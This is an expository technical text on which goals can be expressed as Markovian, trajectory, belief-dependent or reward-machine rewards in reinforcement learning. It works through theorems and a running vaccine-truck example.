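If the outcomes are whole histories, u gives one number to each history. When the designer observes the hidden states, it is a trajectory reward. The increments of u are step rewards, as the previous section showed, but they may depend on everything that came before. To make them depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single transition, and let t·X be the lottery X with t placed in front of every history. The axiom is that, for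 some discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, one is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·X with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and Y otherwise
- t·Y with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and X otherwise

The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. Suppose X and Y are two trips and t is an hour's wait. One fair coin decides between "wait, then X" and "Y", and another decides between "wait, then Y" and "X". Both coins give an even chance of either trip and an even chance of a wait, and they differ only in which trip the wait comes before. Someone who is indifferent between the two coins considers the wait equally bad before either trip.

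In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) [u(X) − u(Y)]

so putting t first multiplies every difference between futures by the same factor. The reward formula follows in one step. Let Y be the empty history, with utility 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). Then

u(t·X) = r(t) + γ(t) u(X)

and repeating this for each transition gives

u(t_1 t_2 t_3 …) = r(t_1) + γ(t_1) r(t_2) + γ(t_1) γ(t_2) r(t_3) + …

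The full result, which Bowling and colleagues call the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when a per-step reward with a transition-dependent discount γ represents them. A constant γ gives the ordinary discounted return. The researchers have also released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

The truck with the thermometer violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the clinic scores trips from a record of the true temperatures. Let X be a cold hour followed by delivery, worth +1, and Y a cold hour followed by discarding the load, worth 0. Putting a hot hour first changes the value of X to −1 and leaves Y at 0. The difference between their values changes from +1 to −1, so γ would have to be −1, which the axiom does not allow.

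If the clinic gave spoiled deliveries 0 instead of −1, the axiom would hold. A delivery in a cold hour would earn a reward of 1, and a hot hour would have γ = 0, which would cancel all later rewards. A discount that varies from step to step can therefore carry a little memory by itself. It can make later rewards count for less or for nothing, but it cannot make a good action bad.

The two-clinic task also breaks the fifth axiom. Child doses are better at the second clinic if the truck left adult doses at the first, and adult doses are better if it left child doses. Under the axiom, the difference in value between child and adult doses at the second clinic would be the same number in both cases, multiplied by a factor that is not negative, so it could not be positive in one case and negative in the other.

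The example of the state that the agent never visits satisfies all five axioms but breaks an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make about policies. They rank policies by the histories they produce, and prefer one policy to another if its histories are better from some length onwards, so two policies that produce the same histories must rank equally.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

The fifth axiom came from earlier work on the discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back, and Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the per-step rewards that fit the low path and the routes with jumps make the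 high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed discount works either, if the three paths are the only states.

Pitis concludes that a rational agent may need a discount that depends on the state and action. Pitis starts from seven axioms, the four classic ones and three about planning, and derives a formula much like the one above, except that the discount may exceed 1 at some steps as long as the future is discounted in the long run. One planning axiom rules out the unvisited-state example by requiring indifference between policies that produce the same process. Pitis also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount under which the best policy is still best and has the same value, though worse policies may be ranked in the wrong order.

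Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified this by starting from preferences over trajectories and adding one condition at a time to the four classic axioms. The results below also include the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of transition t followed by the rest, τ |
|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole sequence |
| Memorylessness: the past never changes the ranking of futures | r(t) + m(t) u(τ), with m(t) > 0 |
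| Temporal γ-indifference: the past shrinks all gaps between futures by the same factor, or leaves them alone | r(t) + γ(t) u(τ), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity: the past changes neither the ranking of futures nor the gaps between them | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Chess and tennis are examples of path-oblivious tasks, since only the final result counts. In gymnastics and diving the judges score the whole performance.

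The table also suggests a quick test for a new task. If past events can reverse which of two futures is better, no per-step reward can express the task, even with a variable discount. The coffee robot's task is an example if an unwanted cup is a nuisance, because bringing coffee is better than staying put when someone has asked for it and worse when no one has.

More recent work examines questions the theorem leaves open. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues settled the reward hypothesis as stated, and uses their axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a preference. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because the rewards can be rescaled without changing any preference. They also stress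 that the theorem depends on the rule used to derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories. Bowling and colleagues chose a natural rule, but other rules might give different answers about what rewards can express.

### Risk and competing objectives

Most people would rather have a reliable 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution by applying to the total a concave function f, which flattens out as its input grows. If G(τ) is the return of a trajectory, f(G(τ)) is a valid trajectory reward, but Skalse and Abate proved that a per-step reward generally cannot have f(G) as its return. If two per-step rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This excludes the exponential,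 logarithmic, power and quadratic functions that economists normally use.

A cautious agent's choices depend on what it already has. Let f be the square root, and let the agent choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 4 gives √4 = 2 and the gamble gives √10 / 2 ≈ 1.58, so it should take the 4. If it has already earned 16, the certain 4 gives √20 ≈ 4.47 and the gamble gives (√16 + √26) / 2 ≈ 4.55, so it should gamble. The reward calculation therefore has to keep track of the running total.

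Skalse and Abate also studied agents with several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for safety. They proved that if a single per-step reward ranks policies correctly, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So, apart from degenerate cases, no single per-step reward can express maximising the worst of several returns, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one return while keeping another above a minimum. Memory does not always help, because these objectives compare averages over many runs. An agent that is fast but unsafe on half its trips and safe but slow on the other half may do tolerably on both averages, even though no trip is both fast and safe.

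A single number cannot express a strict priority for safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. This violates continuity. If X and Y are both safe and X is better, continuity requires some mixture of X and the disaster to be exactly as good as Y. But any chance of disaster makes the mixture worse than Y, and with no chance of disaster it is just X, which is better than Y. The utility then needs two numbers, and the second matters only when the first is tied. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but takes the higher reward where the routes are equally safe. Memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference carry over to this setting, so the agent can still receive its rewards step by step, as pairs of numbers.

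Skalse and Abate also point to instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In a known environment, the designer can express this instruction with a per-step reward that penalises entering any state from which the agent cannot return. But these states differ between environments, so no single reward is right for all of them. To write the reward for a new environment, the designer would first have to find these states, which means doing much of the exploring normally left to the agent.

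### Adding the past to the state

The usual reply to the examples that depend on memory is that the designer chose too small a state. If the state also records which doses the truck left at the first clinic, a per-step reward can give 1 at the second clinic when the doses differ and 0 when they match. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest enlarging the state in this way when preferences are not memoryless. The much older *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that automatically converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent MDP. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for a similar construction that the best policy on the enlarged state is also best for the original reward.

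Adding history to the state always works on runs of finite length for goals that satisfy the four classic axioms, because the state can, in the extreme, contain the entire history. Skalse and Abate make a related point about risk. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state shows everything that has happened, so a new per-step reward can make the return equal any function of the original return. They do not consider this a solution because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

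Adding information to the state can make per-step rewards sufficient, but only because the original state was not enough. If the designer may add anything to the state, the claim that per-step rewards suffice means little more than that the goal has a utility function. The designer also has to know what to add, which is most of the work of specifying the task. For example, once the state includes a bit for "has broken a decoration", the reward is trivial to write.

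The amount of memory needed depends on the task. Pitis merges two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. Even with finitely many original states, there may be uncountably many merged groups. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) finds the smallest memory for tasks of fixed length, in a setting where a person's tastes may depend on past consumption. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and stay equivalent after any further step. Under Haskell's axioms, no smaller memory is enough to evaluate the preferences step by step.

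Haskell's test merges all truck trips that end at the same hour and temperature and on which the hold has been hot at least once, so one extra bit of memory is enough. The cleaning robot must remember the original position of every chair. Other tasks need a count that can grow without limit, and *Reward Machines* notes that a machine with finitely many memory states cannot keep one.

An agent that cannot see the full state may not be able to see the added memory either. The controller always has a record of which doses it left at the first clinic, because its history includes its own actions. But it has to estimate from its readings whether the hold has ever been hot.

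## Tasks that a trajectory reward cannot express

A trajectory reward R can take a whole run into account, so dependence on the past alone does not make a task impossible to express. But the agent maximises the expected value of R, which is an average over possible runs, and this average cannot capture some goals about how often things happen across those runs. When the agent cannot see the full state, a goal may also concern what the agent knows about states and actions, whereas R scores only the states and actions themselves.

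### Comparing 17 ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 methods of specifying an objective, including trajectory rewards. Each method produces a ranking of policies, possibly with ties. One method can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. For every ordered pair of methods, the paper proves whether the first can express the second.

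| Compared with trajectory rewards | Methods |
|---|---|
| Less expressive | discounted per-step rewards; the long-run average of a per-step reward; reward machines; linear temporal logic |
| Equally expressive | the expected value of any function of one return, or of several returns |
| Each can express something the other cannot | any function of one expected return; per-step rewards plus a term for how random the policy's choices are |
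| More expressive | functions or orderings of several expected returns, of expected visit counts, of probability distributions over trajectories, or of policies |

The methods in the second row are, surprisingly, as general as trajectory rewards, even though they start from ordinary discounted returns. The proof uses per-step rewards chosen so that no two trajectories have the same return. For example, if an environment's eight possible transitions have rewards of 1 to 8 and γ = 0.1, the return is a decimal such as 3.172…, whose digits give the transitions in order. A function of the return can then assign each trajectory its own score. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this requires unlimited precision, which no computer has.

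Reward machines, which add a finite memory to per-step rewards, are less expressive partly because they use discounting, under which a tiny change in the policy can change the expected return only slightly. Subramani and colleagues consider runs that never end. On such runs, R can be 1 if the agent never presses a certain button and 0 if it ever does. A policy that never presses the button scores 1, but if it is changed to press the button with probability one in a million at each step, it will eventually do so and score 0.

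The comparison covers environments with finitely many states and actions, all visible to the agent, and policies that depend only on the current state. An agent with a noisy sensor needs policies that depend on its history. The counterexamples that show the limits of trajectory rewards still apply to these policies, because a method that cannot rank the simple policies correctly cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them. The proofs that trajectory rewards can express everything in the first two rows also still hold.

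The last row does change. Expected visit counts record how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. The district from the earlier example wants adult doses at one clinic and child doses at the other. One policy tosses a coin to choose which kind to leave at the first clinic, then leaves the other kind at the second. Another policy tosses a coin and leaves the same kind at both. Each clinic receives adult doses half the time under either policy, so the expected counts are identical even though the first policy always does what the district wants and the second never does.

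A trajectory reward can distinguish these two policies, but no ordering of visit counts can. Subramani and colleagues state the general result for such orderings but leave open whether functions of visit counts and methods based on several expected returns have the same limitation. The clinic example shows that they do, since an expected return is a weighted sum of the same counts. Methods based on whole distributions over trajectories, or on policies, remain more expressive than trajectory rewards.

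### Thresholds and mixtures

Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin before the run starts, then follows policy π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise. The probability of each trajectory is the same weighted average of its probabilities under π₁ and π₂. The expected score is a sum over trajectories, so

J(mixture) = p J(π₁) + (1 − p) J(π₂)

A mixture can never score more than the better of its two policies or less than the worse one.

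A trajectory reward therefore cannot express a goal such as "visit the clinic with probability at least 0.5, and anything above that is equally good". Suppose the truck can visit a remote clinic or skip it, and let R be x for a trip that visits and y for a trip that skips. Always visiting has expected reward x, and deciding by a fair coin toss has expected reward (x + y)/2. The goal treats these policies as equally good, so x must equal y. But then never visiting also has expected reward x, although the goal ranks it lower.

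Subramani and colleagues prove the limit with an example of this form. They also show how to express the goal by applying a function after averaging instead of before. Each call earns a reward of 1, and the policy scores 1 if its expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The same equation rules out preferences about randomness itself. Under a trajectory reward, a mixture of two equally good policies is exactly as good as either one. Some learning methods add a bonus for random choices, which can make a coin toss between two equally good actions better than either action, and a penalty for randomness can make it worse than both.

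If the district cares only about the threshold, the limit does little harm. A reward of 1 for each call makes always calling the best policy, which the district accepts. The limit matters when calls have a cost, because the agent should then make only as many calls as the threshold requires.

### Constraints and strict priorities

Engineering goals often combine a quantity to minimize with a threshold to meet. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a warehouse robot with noisy sensors. The robot must avoid hazardous areas, carry out inspections and recharge when its battery is low. It should also save fuel, as long as the probability of completing the task stays above a chosen level.

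Suppose the truck can take one of two roads. The direct road takes 2 hours and spoils the load with probability 0.2. The long road takes 4 hours and never spoils it. The district wants the shortest average trip that spoils no more than 10 per cent of loads. The best policy is to choose the road by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average trip of 3 hours and spoils exactly 10 per cent of loads. Under a trajectory reward, the coin policy's score is the average of the two roads' scores, so it can be optimal only if both roads score the same. But then always taking the direct road is also optimal, and that spoils twice as many loads as the district allows.

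No penalty for spoilage makes the coin policy the only best one. If a spoiled load counts as 10 extra hours, the direct road's expected total is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 hours, the same as the long road's, and every mixture of the two is equally good. With a smaller penalty, always taking the direct road is best, and with a larger one, always taking the long road is. Kalagarla and colleagues solve a series of ordinary problems without the constraint and let the agent pick one of several plans at random before it starts.

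A large penalty does not create a strict priority for safety either. Suppose the district prefers fast trips to slow ones but will not accept any added risk of losing the truck. Let R be 1 for a fast, safe trip, 0 for a slow, safe trip and −1,000,000 if the truck is lost. A fast policy that loses the truck with probability ε scores

(1 − ε) − 1,000,000 ε

This is above 0 whenever ε is below about one in a million, so the agent will accept a risk that small to save time. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. If the agent has only finitely many deterministic policies to choose from, a large enough penalty will rank them correctly, because their risks cannot differ by arbitrarily small amounts. To set that penalty, the designer has to know how small those differences can be.

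Subramani and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in general, no function that gives each policy a single number can represent a strict priority. Suppose safety has strict priority over speed. Let p be the probability of a safe trip and q the probability of a fast one, and suppose the policies cover every combination of p and q. For each p, the scores must increase with q, so they span a range. Every score for a higher p must exceed every score for a lower p, so no two ranges overlap. Each range contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), and these fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for every value of p.

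### Whether such goals are reasonable

These goals conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from the previous section. If an environment has finitely many trajectories and only their probabilities matter, any ranking of policies that no trajectory reward can express must violate independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that one might therefore doubt whether the more expressive methods offer much benefit.

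Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained goals can violate both axioms, as in the example of the two roads. The district prefers the long road to the direct one because the direct road exceeds the spoilage limit. Independence requires the district to keep that preference when each option is mixed evenly with the long road. But mixing the direct road with the long one gives the coin policy, which stays within the limit and takes 3 hours on average, while mixing the long road with itself still takes 4. The district therefore prefers the mix that includes the direct road, which reverses its original preference.

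The coin policy is better than the long road, and the long road is better than the direct one. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the coin policy and the direct road to be exactly as good as the long road. No such mixture exists. Adding any further chance of the direct road to the coin policy pushes spoilage above 10 per cent, which makes the mixture worse than the long road. If no further chance is added, the mixture is just the coin policy, which is better than the long road.

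A defender of the axioms can point out that if the coin comes up "direct", the district sends out a truck with a 20 per cent risk of spoilage, which it would have refused to do without the coin. That the coin might have landed the other way doesn't help the people waiting for this load.

The district can reasonably reply that it is responsible for a year of deliveries, and that the 10 per cent limit applies to all of them together. But this makes a trajectory reward possible, because if a trajectory is a year of 100 trips, R can impose a penalty when more than 10 loads spoil. This goal differs slightly from the original. Under the coin policy, more than 10 loads would spoil in about 42 per cent of years, so the new reward may favour a more cautious policy, or one that switches to the long road after a run of losses.

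Many researchers do not regard the axioms as binding. Bowling and colleagues recall that the independence axiom originally made people sceptical of the whole theory. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom to obtain utilities with several dimensions. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. Vamplew and colleagues, whom Subramani and colleagues cite, argue that a single-number reward is not enough to develop and align artificial general intelligence.

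The case for strict priorities seems stronger than the case for thresholds. Someone may sincerely refuse to trade any safety for speed. But few people think that reaching the clinic with probability 0.499 is as bad as never reaching it, while reaching it with probability 0.5 is as good as reaching it with certainty. A threshold is usually a simple rule that approximates a more gradual preference, and a trajectory reward may express that preference well enough.

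### Goals about what the agent knows

Sometimes an agent's goal is to find something out. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) used data from a tracking system in a shopping mall, where the agent tries to know where people are but can use only a few of the cameras at each step. Reducing uncertainty is itself the goal in this task, whereas in an ordinary POMDP information is useful only because it helps the agent earn other rewards.

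No reward on hidden states and actions can express this directly. Suppose the truck's controller should earn more the surer it is about the temperature. Let b be its belief that the hold is hot. For a fixed action a, the expected reward is

b r(hot, a) + (1 − b) r(cold, a)

which is a straight line in b. Its value at b = 0.5 is the average of its values at 0 and 1. But a reward for certainty should be high at both ends and low in the middle.

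In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, proposed letting the reward depend on the belief itself. One of their examples is the search for a hidden object. An agent can know where the object is without ever having seen it, if it has already checked everywhere else. A standard choice of reward is negative entropy,

ρ(b) = log₂ |S| + Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s)

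where |S| is the number of hidden states. With two states, ρ is 1 when the agent is certain and 0 when it gives each state a probability of one half.

| | Chance | Belief that the hold is hot | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | – | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| After a cold reading | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.90 |
| After a hot reading | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average of ρ after the reading is 0.74, so the reading is worth 0.21. A reward on temperature would give no credit for the reading itself, because its expected value is linear in the belief and the reading leaves the average belief unchanged at 0.82 × 0.012 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.1.

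A reward on the whole trajectory of hidden states and actions can pay the agent for looking, but it cannot always pay it for looking at the right time. Suppose the controller's first reading can be cold, unclear or hot, leaving it with a belief of 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. It can then buy a perfect second reading for 0.5. This raises ρ by 1 after an unclear reading but only by about 0.08 after either of the others, so the controller should buy it only after an unclear one. Under a trajectory reward, let d(hot) and d(cold) be the expected gain from buying the reading when the hold is hot or cold. Given belief b, the expected gain is

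b d(hot) + (1 − b) d(cold)

The gain at 0.5 is again the average of the gains at 0.01 and 0.99, so if buying is a mistake after a cold reading and after a hot one, it is also a mistake after an unclear one.

A reward on histories can express this goal because, with a known model, the history determines the belief, which makes ρ a function of the history. Every trajectory reward has an equivalent on histories, as shown earlier, but this example shows that the converse is false. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes the related point that some decision processes on beliefs have optimal policies that are not optimal for any POMDP. Unlike thresholds on probabilities, the controller's goal satisfies all four axioms when they apply to histories.

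Rewards on beliefs need not make planning much harder. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if ρ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards towards certainty, the best achievable value is also a convex function of the belief. Standard planners already represent the value as the highest of many flat surfaces, and they can approximate ρ in the same way, using its tangents. The error shrinks as tangents are added at more closely spaced beliefs, even for entropy, whose slope becomes infinite at certainty. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) extends the approach to planners that search a tree of simulated futures.

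### Paying for correct guesses

A designer can also have the agent guess the hidden state and reward it for guessing correctly. Araya-López and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where the reward can depend on whether the final diagnosis is correct. The guess is part of the action, so the reward is an ordinary function of the hidden state and the action. For each guess, the expected reward is still a straight line in the belief. But the agent can change its guess as its belief changes, so its best expected reward follows the highest of these lines at each belief, which makes a convex curve.

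A reward for correct guesses can ignore information that an entropy-based reward would count. Suppose the controller gets a reward of 1 for guessing the temperature correctly. Without a reading, it guesses "cold" and is right 90 per cent of the time. After a cold reading it should still guess "cold", and after a hot reading both guesses are equally likely to be right. Overall, it is still right 90 per cent of the time, so the reading does not increase its expected reward.

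More detailed guesses solve this. The controller can announce a probability for each temperature and receive a reward of 1 + log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the true one. Its best choice is to announce its actual belief, and its expected reward is then exactly ρ(b). An exact match requires infinitely many possible announcements, but a finite list can come close. Satsangi and colleagues proved that when the belief reward is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one can convert a problem with rewards on beliefs, along with its policy, into one with rewards for guesses, or the reverse, without changing the policy's value.

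*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) calculates the error from replacing entropy with a reward for predictions, including one that is either 1 or 0. Researchers have used the 1-or-0 reward to train neural networks to classify images and answer questions, so by the paper's account those networks approximately maximise information gain.

The two kinds of reward differ if the agent's model is wrong. A controller that wrongly treats its sensor as perfect is certain after every reading, so it always earns the full ρ. It would earn less if it were rewarded for correct guesses, because some of its guesses would be wrong. But someone has to find out the true temperature to reward guesses, whereas the controller can compute ρ by itself.

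Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what will turn up. This answers the objection that information is only a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should reward what the agent does with it. Satsangi and colleagues add that someone outside the model, such as a human operator watching the cameras, may decide how to use the information.

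This defence is reasonable when the later decision is unknown, but when the decision is known, rewarding lower entropy can favour information that does not affect it. In the hourly task from the first section, the controller should flag the hour if its belief that the hold is hot is above 0.2 and pass it otherwise. Moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces entropy, but the controller should flag the hour either way.

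Entropy can also measure uncertainty about things other than the physical state. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) model a leader that tries to work out which type of person it is dealing with by offering payments that make different types behave differently. They compare this to a teacher designing an exam to separate stronger students from weaker ones. The leader minimises the sum of its remaining entropy about the type and the cost of the payments.

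A reward for certainty alone can have bad effects if the agent's actions change the world. If the truck's controller could switch off the cooling, it could let the hold get hot and receive the full reward for being certain that it was hot. This cannot happen in the model of Satsangi and colleagues, because choosing a camera does not move the people in the mall. In other models, the designer can reward both certainty and performance on the task. For example, *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (2024) proposes a reward that balances finding the correct hypothesis against doing well at the underlying task.

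## Writing the reward as a finite machine

Even when a trajectory reward can express a goal, someone still has to write the reward down. An environment with 10 hidden states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs at each step, so a run of 20 steps has 40^20, or about 10^32, possible trajectories. An arbitrary R needs a separate number for each. *Rewarding Behaviors* points out that runs with no fixed end have infinitely many histories to list.

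Real goals usually follow a rule that needs much less information. To score the vaccine truck's trip, the clinic needs to know only whether the hold was ever hot and whether the controller delivered. The same rule works for a trip of any length.

### Labels and machine states

A labelling function L takes one step of the trajectory, (s, a, s'), and returns its label, the set of named events that are true at that step. Two events are enough for the truck. The event "hot" is true if the hold is hot during the hour, and "deliver" is true if the controller delivers. An hour in which the controller delivers from a hot hold has the label {hot, deliver}. An hour on the road with a cold hold has the empty label { }.

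The labelling function uses the hidden state, so "hot" is true whenever the hold is hot, whatever the sensor shows. *Reward Machines* describes events as things the agent can detect, which makes sense when the agent sees the full state. An agent that cannot see the full state may have to guess the label, and the next section covers the errors that result.

A reward machine turns a sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards. It has four parts:

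- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u_0
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the label is σ
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step
- optionally, some terminal states, after which there are no more rewards

The truck needs two machine states, "never hot" and "has been hot", and starts in "never hot".

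| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| never hot | { } | never hot | 0 |
| never hot | {hot} | has been hot | 0 |
| never hot | {deliver} | never hot | +1 |
| never hot | {hot, deliver} | has been hot | −1 |
| has been hot | { } or {hot} | has been hot | 0 |
| has been hot | {deliver} or {hot, deliver} | has been hot | −1 |

Suppose the hold is cold, then hot, then cold, and the controller delivers in the third hour. The labels are { }, {hot} and {deliver}. The machine moves to "has been hot" in the second hour, and the rewards are 0, 0 and −1, which sum to −1, the clinic's score for a spoiled delivery. These six rows are enough to score a trip of any length, even though the number of possible temperature sequences doubles with every hour.

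This is the simple form of a reward machine. In the general form, each machine state has its own per-step reward function r(s, a, s'), so the reward can also depend on details that the labels leave out, such as how much fuel the truck used. An ordinary per-step reward function is a reward machine with one state.

*Reward Machines* also gives the exact limit of the method. A finite machine can express a reward if the reward depends on the past only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. When runs have bounded length, a machine can express any reward by remembering the entire trajectory. That machine would be as big as the list it was supposed to replace, so a reward machine is useful only when the task needs little memory.

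### The product POMDP

Adding the machine's state to the hidden state makes the reward Markovian again. The resulting product POMDP has the following parts.

| Part | In the product |
|---|---|
| States | pairs (s, u) of a hidden state and a machine state |
| Starting distribution | (s, u_0) with probability μ(s) |
| Actions | the same as before |
| Transitions | from (s, u) to (s', u') with probability T(s, a, s') if u' = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s')), and 0 otherwise |
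| Observations | in state (s, u), the agent sees o with probability O(s, o) |
| Reward | δ_r(u, L(s, a, s')) |

The truck's product has four states, because the hold is either hot or cold now and either has or has not been hot in an earlier hour. If the hold is hot now for the first time, the machine is still in "never hot", because it changes state only at the end of the hour. The next hour is hot with probability 0.1 and cold with probability 0.9, as always, and in both cases the machine will be in "has been hot".

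The reward for a step now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next hidden state, so it is Markovian. Every policy also has the same expected return in the product as in the original task. The machine is deterministic, so each trajectory of the original POMDP determines exactly one sequence of machine states, and the corresponding trajectory in the product has the same probability and total reward. The observations are the same too, so the agent sees the same histories and can choose from the same policies.

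*Reward Machines* constructs the product for an MDP. The agent sees s and s' there, so it can work out the label and always knows the machine's state. In a POMDP, the observation depends only on s, so the agent may not know the machine's state, as is the case for the truck's controller.

What the controller can have is a belief over pairs. The update is the one from the first section, applied to the product:

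b'(s', u') = O(s', o) · Σ T(s, a, s') b(s, u) / P(o | b, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, u) for which δ_u(u, L(s, a, s')) = u'. For the two-hour trip, this gives the following beliefs after the second reading.

| Product state | After cold, cold | After hot, cold |
|---|---|---|
| cold now, never hot before | 0.976 | 0.494 |
| cold now, hot before | 0.012 | 0.494 |
| hot now, never hot before | 0.012 | 0.006 |
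| hot now, hot before | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Value of delivering | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The beliefs over pairs differ between the two columns, unlike the belief about the current temperature. Each reward in the product depends on a single step, so the controller needs only its belief over pairs and can again discard its history.

Adding the machine makes the model larger, because the number of states is multiplied by the number of machine states. For the truck, two states become four. For the cleaning robot that has to return ten chairs to their places, the machine alone has nearly ten million states. The effect on planning depends on the method, as a later section explains.

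### Goals as formulas

Drawing a machine by hand is easy for the truck but error-prone for a task with a dozen conditions. An alternative is to write the conditions in temporal logic and let a program build the machine. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied a version for finite sequences. Each formula is true or false at each step of a sequence of labels. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators for time:

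- *next* φ is true if there is a next step and φ is true there.
- φ *until* ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- *eventually* φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- *always* φ is true if φ is true now and at every later step.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. If the trip ends with the controller's decision, the clinic's score for the truck is +1 when the sequence satisfies "(always not hot) and (eventually deliver)" and −1 when it satisfies "(eventually hot) and (eventually deliver)".

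Some formulas mean different things on finite and infinite sequences. On an infinite sequence, "always eventually φ" means that φ is true infinitely often. On a finite one, De Giacomo and Vardi note, it means only that φ is true at the last step, because "eventually φ" must hold at that step and there is no later step at which φ could become true.

### Turning a formula into a machine by hand

Take the coffee robot's rule that it must answer every request:

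always (if request, then eventually coffee)

After each label, the method computes what the rest of the sequence must satisfy. It needs only two facts: "always φ" requires φ now and "always φ" for the rest, and "eventually φ" requires either φ now or "eventually φ" for the rest.

Call the whole formula G. At the start, the sequence must satisfy G. If the next label contains no request, or contains both a request and coffee, the rest must satisfy G again and nothing more. If it contains a request without coffee, the rest must satisfy

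G and (eventually coffee)

Once that is the requirement, a label with coffee reduces it to G. Any other label leaves the requirement unchanged, even if it contains another request.

No other requirements can arise, so the machine has two states, "nothing owed" (G) and "coffee owed" (G and eventually coffee). The formula is true if the sequence ends in "nothing owed", because an "always" condition holds trivially when no steps are left, and false if it ends in "coffee owed", because no more coffee can arrive. For the labels {request}, { }, {coffee}, {request}, the machine moves through "coffee owed", "coffee owed", "nothing owed" and "coffee owed", so the formula is false.

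Writing out the machine also shows that three requests followed by a single cup of coffee satisfy the formula. If each person should get a cup, the robot needs a different rule and more memory.

This machine only accepts or rejects sequences, so the designer still has to decide when to give the reward. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) describes two options. The designer can give the reward at every step at which the sequence so far satisfies the formula. The coffee robot would then earn a reward at every step when no request is outstanding, including every step before the first request. Or the designer can give the reward only for the complete sequence. To do this, the paper adds an action "stop" that makes an event "done" true, and changes each formula φ to "done and φ". An agent with several formulas must then satisfy them all at the end, and gets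 no credit for having satisfied one of them earlier. This option matches a trajectory reward, which scores the finished run.

### How large the machine can get

A program can carry out the same steps for any formula, but the machine may be enormous. Each requirement that can arise combines parts of the formula, and a formula with n parts has up to 2^n sets of parts. A formula can often come true in several ways, and while it is unclear which will happen, the machine must track a collection of these sets. There are up to 2^(2^n) such collections, which is more than 4 billion for n = 5. This double exponential is the worst case, and Brafman and colleagues report that most machines are manageable.

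Some short conditions require large machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a reward whenever some event happened exactly k steps earlier. The machine has to store one bit for each of the last k steps, because each will later determine whether a reward is given. With k = 20 it needs 2^20, or about a million, states. No translation can produce a smaller machine, because any two different records of the last 20 steps will lead to different rewards at some later step.

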